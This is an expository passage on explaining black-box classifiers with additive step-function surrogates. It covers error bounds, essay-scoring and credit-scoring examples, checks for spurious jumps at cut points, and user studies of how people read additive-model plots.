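The transformer proof depends on one architecture, but *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) derives limits for any method that explains a single case by giving each feature one number. The paper deletes features by setting them to zero, or inserts them into an input of zeros, and compares the true change in the output with the sum of those features' numbers. The total error is the sum of the absolute differences over all 2^d subsets of d features.

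The simplest example in You et al. is the product of d features, each 0 or 1, evaluated where all of them are 1. Deleting any feature or group of features lowers the product from 1 to 0, so the contributions in every group should add up to 1. This is already impossible with two features, because each would need a contribution of 1 and the pair would then add up to 2. You et al. write the smallest possible total error as a linear program and prove a lower bound on it. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the error for insertion when the output is the sum of two products that share a third of the features. They call these features correlated, meaning that the features are multiplied together, though they could be statistically independent.

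You et al. computed the bounds for up to 20 features, found roughly exponential growth, and conjectured that it continues. The number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the total error can rise while the average error per subset falls. For the product, if we give each feature a contribution of 2/d, the total deletion error is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for 20, close to the curve that You et al. fitted. The average falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

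The result also depends heavily on the test. With insertion instead of deletion, assigning every feature a contribution of zero is wrong for only one subset of the product, the one that contains all the features. The total error is then 1, even though the explanation is uninformative. The bounds are good evidence that single-feature numbers can't pass every deletion test even for a very simple function, but they don't measure the error for a trained network on its usual inputs.

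You and colleagues also prove that the error disappears if each group of features that multiply together gets a single number. Their Sum-of-Parts models apply this idea to real networks. For each image, a trained module picks up to 20 groups of patches, with each group covering 20% of the image. A pretrained network scores each group with the rest of the image masked, and the model's output is a weighted sum of those scores.

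The weights and scores account exactly for the output of a Sum-of-Parts model, but that model is a new classifier and less accurate than the original network. On ImageNet-S, an image dataset, its error rate was 27%, compared with 10% for the original. BagNet, an earlier model that adds up scores for fixed patches, had an error rate of 50%. On a text classification task the increase in error was smaller, from 32% for the original network to 37% for the Sum-of-Parts model. The groups change from one image to the next, so a Sum-of-Parts model has no fixed features to plot. The score of each group also still comes from a network that nobody can interpret.

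Deletion and masking can also produce inputs unlike any the network saw in training. A network that has never seen an image with 80% of its patches missing may respond to one in strange ways, just as a classifier may respond strangely to the made-up applicants used in partial dependence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions: the contributions must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked texts during training. If an additive explanation fails a masking test on a network trained only on complete inputs, some of the error may come from the masks.

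### Named features computed from the text

Analysts can avoid tokens and pixels by fitting a surrogate to named features that they compute from the input, such as the number of sentences in an essay. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for networks that mark school essays. They used three writing tasks from grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 essays each, and two marks per essay, one for Expression and one for Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics. They trained a DeBERTa model, a transformer related to BERT, for each of the six combinations of task and mark. The models agreed well with human markers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.78 to 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

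They then described every essay by 61 features, including average sentence length, vocabulary, connecting words and punctuation problems. They tried four ways of predicting the networks' scores from these features. In the table, R² measures how closely the predictions match the networks' scores, and the ranges cover the six models.

| Surrogate | Inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Six themes chosen by the researchers, each an average of several features | 0.33 to 0.57 |
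| Linear regression | Three to ten averages of features that correlate with each other | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Linear regression | Up to eight factors from a factor analysis | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Only the random forest was tested on unseen essays. The regressions were tested on the essays they were fitted to, but they had at most ten inputs and thousands of essays, so this can't have helped them much and doesn't explain the gap.

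The cause of the gap is less clear. The regressions lost information by merging features, allowed only straight lines, and left out interactions. The forest had none of these restrictions, and Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't tell which one mattered. A sum of step functions of all 61 features would keep the features separate and allow curves, but not interactions. Hemenway and Wolfe didn't fit one, so the 0.81 to 0.95 doesn't measure how well additive steps would do. Boosted stumps would be easy to fit to the same scores, and any remaining gap to the forest on unseen essays would suggest how much interactions contribute.

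Even a surrogate that fits existing essays perfectly could miss much of the network's behavior. Two essays with the same 61 feature values get the same score from the surrogate, even if their content differs. Writing "decrease" where the evidence shows an increase changes almost none of the features, but it might well change the network's output. The feature names can also mislead. The software's "average word frequency" is really a function of word length, and its measure of a complete response reaches its maximum at five sentences. The grammar feature checks only a few patterns of subject-verb agreement.

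In all six forests, the most important feature was "cohesion strength", which combines the word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. An additive surrogate could therefore use this single feature to capture an interaction between overlap and length. This may well raise fidelity, but a reader of the plot couldn't tell whether the network responds to overlap, to length or to both.

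The Conventions models are the most troubling. A researcher had matched features to the marking criteria before looking at their importance. For Expression, the matched features accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features, but for Conventions they accounted for only 12% to 18%. Perhaps the networks give higher marks to long, connected essays when they should be marking grammar. Hemenway and Wolfe point out that the grammar features may instead be too crude, or the matching incomplete. A high R² doesn't show which explanation is right, because if students who write longer essays also make fewer mistakes, the surrogate can fit well using length in place of grammar even if the network responds only to the mistakes.

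The network takes text and has no input called "cohesion strength", so an analyst can't overwrite that feature and query the black box again, as they could with tabular data. Raising the overlap between sentences means rewriting them, which will usually change their length and vocabulary too. The partial dependence of the network on a computed feature is therefore well defined only once we decide how to edit the text. Editing is still the best way to find out what the network responds to. For example, one could correct only the punctuation in a few hundred essays and see how much their Conventions scores rise.

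### Named concepts inside image networks

Counting sentences is easy, but detecting an animal's stripes in a photograph takes another vision model. From 2017 on, researchers therefore looked for named concepts inside the classifier itself. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods for this. In a typical one, people label images as striped or not striped, and a simple model, usually linear, learns to predict the label from the outputs of one layer of the network. The simple model's weights form a vector, and the weighted sum of the layer's outputs for a new image indicates how strongly the concept is present.

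In the u² example, u is such a weighted sum. If someone finds it and uses it as a feature, one plot with a clear curve replaces 100 flat ones, and the additive share rises from 1% to 100%. Real networks are probably harder to explain this way, because their scores may depend on things nobody thought to label. For example, a model trained to detect cows may partly detect the grass they stand on.

A layer can also contain information that the classifier doesn't use, so predicting stripes accurately from a layer is no evidence that stripes affect the class. TCAV, a method from 2018, tests whether they do by measuring how the score changes when the layer's output moves slightly in the direction of the concept's vector. In concept bottleneck models, developers avoid the problem by training one layer so that each unit in it stands for a named concept. If the rest of such a network were a sum of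 step functions of those units, the plots would describe that part exactly. A reader would still have to check that the unit labelled "striped" responds to stripes.

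## Whether a reader can rely on the plotted steps

Fidelity measures compare the surrogate's scores with the classifier's and don't involve readers. People who use the surrogate see sudden jumps in the plots and have to decide what they mean. This problem is especially serious for lenders because they owe explanations to individual applicants.

### The objection from credit scoring

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive the reasons by choosing a reference applicant whom the model would approve and dividing the difference in log-odds between the two applicants among the features. In an additive model, each feature's share is the difference between its levels for the two applicants.

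Suppose the lender used the step-function surrogate itself to make decisions, approving anyone with log-odds above 0. Two applicants each earn 45,000 dollars, and their debt ratios are 39.9% and 40.1%. Their log-odds are 0.9 and −0.6, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. In the explanation, the whole difference of 1.5 comes from 0.2 percentage points of debt. An applicant with the same income and a debt ratio of 70% would get the same explanation as the applicant at 40.1%.

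Nair and colleagues object that in a piecewise-constant model this gap stays the same however similar the two applicants are, and that nobody could justify such a rule to the applicant who was refused. They are criticizing models used to make decisions, including the common practice of binning features in credit scoring, and they want scores to vary continuously with continuous features.

Any approval threshold separates some nearly identical applicants, but with a continuous score their log-odds are almost equal, and the lender can honestly tell the refused applicant that the decision was close. The step model gives these two applicants probabilities of 0.71 and 0.35, which makes a close case look clear.

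Whether this counts against a surrogate depends on the black box. If the black box is a tree ensemble whose own score drops at 40%, a faithful explanation has to show the drop, and the applicant's complaint is about the lender's classifier. If the black box's score falls gradually, the surrogate created the gap, and the lender shouldn't use the surrogate to explain decisions about applicants near a cut point.

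### Tables and edits

Steps do have practical advantages over curves. With two features and three levels each, the surrogate can produce only nine scores, so one table contains every decision it can make:

| Income (thousand dollars) | Debt ratio under 20% | 20% to under 40% | 40% and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.5, approve | −0.5, refuse | −2.0, refuse |
| 30 to under 60 | 1.9, approve | 0.9, approve | −0.6, refuse |
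| 60 and over | 3.0, approve | 2.0, approve | 0.5, approve |

If a table lists a decision for every combination of feature levels, a loan officer can look up a decision without adding anything. An auditor can take real applicants from each cell, query the black box, and count how often it agrees with the table. The table soon becomes impractical as features are added, because ten features with three levels each have 59,049 combinations. Separate one-feature tables for the same features would contain only 30 numbers.

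There is some evidence that people read such tables well. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, used decision tables to display rules extracted from neural networks on two real credit datasets. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared decision tables with binary decision trees and two kinds of rules in a test with users. People solved problems significantly more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, and preferred them. But a decision table lists the outcome for each combination of conditions, as the table above does, so the result supports small tables of decisions more than it supports plots whose levels the reader has to add up.

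A step is also easy to edit, since changing one number leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Wang, Kale and colleagues worked with physicians on GAM Changer, a tool for correcting problematic patterns in additive models through such edits. Like the edits in DeforestVis, these edits help only someone who intends to use the additive model as the classifier.

### Checking a jump on both sides of the cut point

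An analyst can find out whether a jump belongs to the black box by querying it on both sides of the cut point. Take n real cases whose value of feature j is already close to the cut point t, so that the changes are small and realistic. Then compute

J(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(row i with xⱼ = t + δ) − f(row i with xⱼ = t − δ)]

for smaller and smaller values of δ. If the black box really jumps at t, J(δ) settles at the height of the jump. If the score only slopes there, J(δ) shrinks towards zero.

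The table shows what the analyst would find at a debt ratio of 40% for three possible black boxes. The first black box's score drops by 1.5 exactly at 40%. The second's score falls by 1.5 between 39.5% and 40.5%, as a neural network's might. The third's score falls by 0.06 per percentage point from 30% to 60%.

| δ (percentage points) | Sudden drop | Steep fall | Gradual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
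| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.012 |

A steep fall is continuous, but applicants at 39% and 41% still get very different scores, so a step describes it well for most purposes. If the fall is gradual, binning has created the jump. With 200 applicants and three values of δ, the check takes 1,200 queries for each cut point.

A small J(δ) can also mean that the cut point is slightly misplaced. If the real drop is at 41%, the analyst will see it at δ = 5 but not at δ = 0.1, and should query a fine grid of values between 35% and 45%. The analyst may also want to look at the individual differences, since opposite jumps can cancel out in the average.

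### Different shapes with the same accuracy

The choice of fitting algorithm can also create or remove a jump. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of additive model on the true labels of ten classification datasets, so the models were classifiers, not surrogates. The four best kinds had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their plots could disagree completely.

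On data about 6,172 criminal defendants, an EBM and a greedy version of it predicted reoffending about equally well, with AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745. The greedy version adds each new tree to the feature that helps most, whereas the ordinary EBM cycles through the features. The greedy model's plot showed little or no effect of race, while the ordinary EBM's showed a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues explain that, because of concurvity, a greedy algorithm can attribute the effect of race to features correlated with it, so a reader would see a flat plot and suspect nothing.

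One jump in intensive-care data was real. Staff rarely measure a certain indicator of lung function in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM and a fused-lasso model both showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly that value. A smooth spline couldn't show this drop, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600.

Chang and colleagues' other example is less convincing. They attribute dips in the tree-based models' risk curves, at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, to doctors treating patients more aggressively above each threshold. But they also simulated new labels for the same patient features, using a model with known shape functions. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. At least part of the pattern in the real data may therefore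 come from the trees.

They repeated such simulations on six datasets with five kinds of true model. For each simulated dataset, they gave 100 points to the algorithm that came closest to the true shape functions and 0 to the one furthest away. The last column of the table shows each algorithm's worst score on each dataset, averaged across the six datasets.

| Algorithm | Average AUC, real labels | Worst-case recovery |
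|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

The points only rank the algorithms, so a score of 53.8 does not mean that an algorithm recovered 54% of the truth. Each algorithm did best when the true model was of its own kind. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, but they also ranked models higher for spreading effects over many features and detecting sudden anomalies, which suits trees. EBMs were hardly better than splines at recovering the truth.

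This problem should be smaller for surrogates, because they are trained on the black box's scores, which contain much less noise than labels. Disagreements are also easier to settle. If a tree surrogate shows a jump at 225 and a spline surrogate doesn't, the analyst can query the black box at 224 and 226, whereas someone modelling patients' deaths has no black box to query. It therefore makes sense to fit a surrogate with two different algorithms and check where the plots differ.

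### What people get from the plots

Even a correct plot can be misread. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of income trained on census data, with plots to explain it. Six people had plots of an additive model, and five had SHAP plots of boosted trees. The data and the task contained six common problems for them to find. In one, the researchers had cut the hours worked per week into arbitrary bins at 30, 60 and 90, and three of the 11 noticed. In another, they had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which caused a spike in the plot, and four noticed. One participant saw the spike, didn't know what caused it, and decided it made sense.

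On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what the score axis of the one-feature plots measured, and another 7.5% were partly right. Most of the others either repeated the axis title or were wrong. However, readers of the additive model's plots answered more factual questions correctly than readers of the SHAP plots, and with less effort.

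About half of the survey's participants got nonsensical explanations, in which the least important features appeared under the names of the most important ones. These people had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. The participants first saw the plots in this survey, which took about 44 minutes. Regular users might do better, since more experienced participants were more cautious.

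Doctors did rather well on a narrower task. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 hospital doctors a ten-minute video and then eight plots from a model of deaths in intensive care. Four of the plots were for pairs of features. The doctors read off risks and feature values correctly 91% of the time and correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots, where guessing would give about 50%. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", so they were probably confident in some of their wrong answers.

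Hegselmann and colleagues asked the doctors which of the eight functions should stay in the model, and the doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01. Some doctors accepted only plots that matched medical knowledge, while others kept most of the plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution. Reading a plot correctly is evidently much easier than deciding whether it reveals a fault.

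The model used up to 256 bins per feature, some too narrow to see, and the doctors complained about tiny bins and about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using fewer bins, and had already left the invisible ones out of their questions about reading values. The log-odds scale may be another obstacle. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* reports a user study in which people got limited and misleading explanations from logistic models, which also add contributions to log-odds. A plot could help by showing what a step means for a typical applicant, such as a fall in probability from 0.71 to 0.35.

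### Error bars, data density and fidelity

A level on a plot is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and nothing in the flat line shows how many. Suppose the analyst tests the loan surrogate on 4,164 new applicants and adds three columns to the debt table:

| Debt ratio | Level | Applicants | Standard error of the level | RMSE against the black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | +0.8 | 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
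| 20% to under 40% | −0.2 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 40% and over | −1.7 | 64 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

The standard error is roughly the RMSE divided by the square root of the number of applicants, assuming that about as many applicants were used to build the surrogate. The RMSE is 0.37 over all applicants but more than three times as high for heavily indebted applicants, whom the lender is most likely to refuse. A single fidelity figure hides this difference because so few applicants are in the last row.

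More applicants would reduce the standard error, but the RMSE would stay near 1.2 if the effect of heavy debt on the black box's output depends on income. Narrow error bars therefore don't mean that the level is right for each applicant.

In a joint fit, the analyst can get error bars by refitting the surrogate on resampled rows. Wide bars can be a sign of concurvity. Resampling doesn't reveal errors that the algorithm makes every time, such as the jump at 225.

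The number of cases matters most at the ends of a feature's range. Chang and colleagues found that splines extrapolated too confidently where data were thin, and Hegselmann and colleagues found that wide bins in such regions gave outliers implausible risks. A histogram under each plot shows where data are thin. Hegselmann and colleagues built histograms into their tool but left them and confidence intervals out of the test to keep it simple. Their study therefore can't show whether doctors would have used them.

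### Explaining the black box or replacing it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects after-the-fact explanations of black boxes in high-stakes settings because they may not represent the model's behaviour faithfully, as Kaur and colleagues summarise her argument. She thinks the lender should use an interpretable model to make its decisions. If an additive surrogate reproduces every score, the lender can use it in place of the black box. Otherwise, its plots are wrong about some applicants, who can't tell that they are affected.

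Using an additive model often sacrifices little accuracy. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, EBMs and boosted trees that could use interactions both had an average AUC of 0.866, and random forests had 0.855. But on one set of intensive-care data, the random forest reached 0.860 and the best additive model 0.835, so a lender would need to compare the models on its own data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, also notes that additive models usually handle only a few interactions and don't extend naturally to more than two classes.

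An additive model can also be too large for anyone to review. Hegselmann and colleagues trained one on 714 features that matched the best neural network on their task (AUC 0.872 versus 0.870). Nobody could check 714 plots, and the model also had terms for pairs of features, so they showed doctors the plots from a 34-feature version, which had an AUC of 0.850.

Auditors usually can't follow Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead, because they have to examine a classifier that someone else has already deployed. Replacing the classifier also wouldn't explain its past decisions, and an applicant it refused last year is owed the reasons for that refusal. These reasons for explaining a black box don't apply to a lender that is still choosing its model, which would need evidence that the black box is accurate enough to justify the loss of transparency.

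To explain a single refusal, the lender may not need a surrogate. The method of Nair and colleagues queries the black box directly and computes Shapley values for the change from the reference applicant to the refused one. This takes four queries with two features and 1,024 with ten. In an example using simulated credit-card data, the refused applicant had a predicted probability of default of 0.294 and the reference applicant 0.016. The age of the credit history accounted for about 60% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for 31%. The method doesn't bin features, so it can't introduce an artificial jump, but its results depend on the choice of reference applicant.

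Imperfect plots can still help an auditor who is looking for faults across all applicants. The auditor can follow up a suspicious step by changing that feature for real applicants and querying the black box. Tan and colleagues confirmed the fault in their credit network this way, and a fault confirmed like this is real whatever the surrogate's R². A flat plot is much weaker evidence that a feature has no effect. The plot for race may be flat because the surrogate assigned the effect to a correlated feature, or because opposite effects in different groups cancelled out. To check, the auditor would have to change race for each applicant and query the black box, and even then a classifier that used zip codes as a substitute for race would pass the test.
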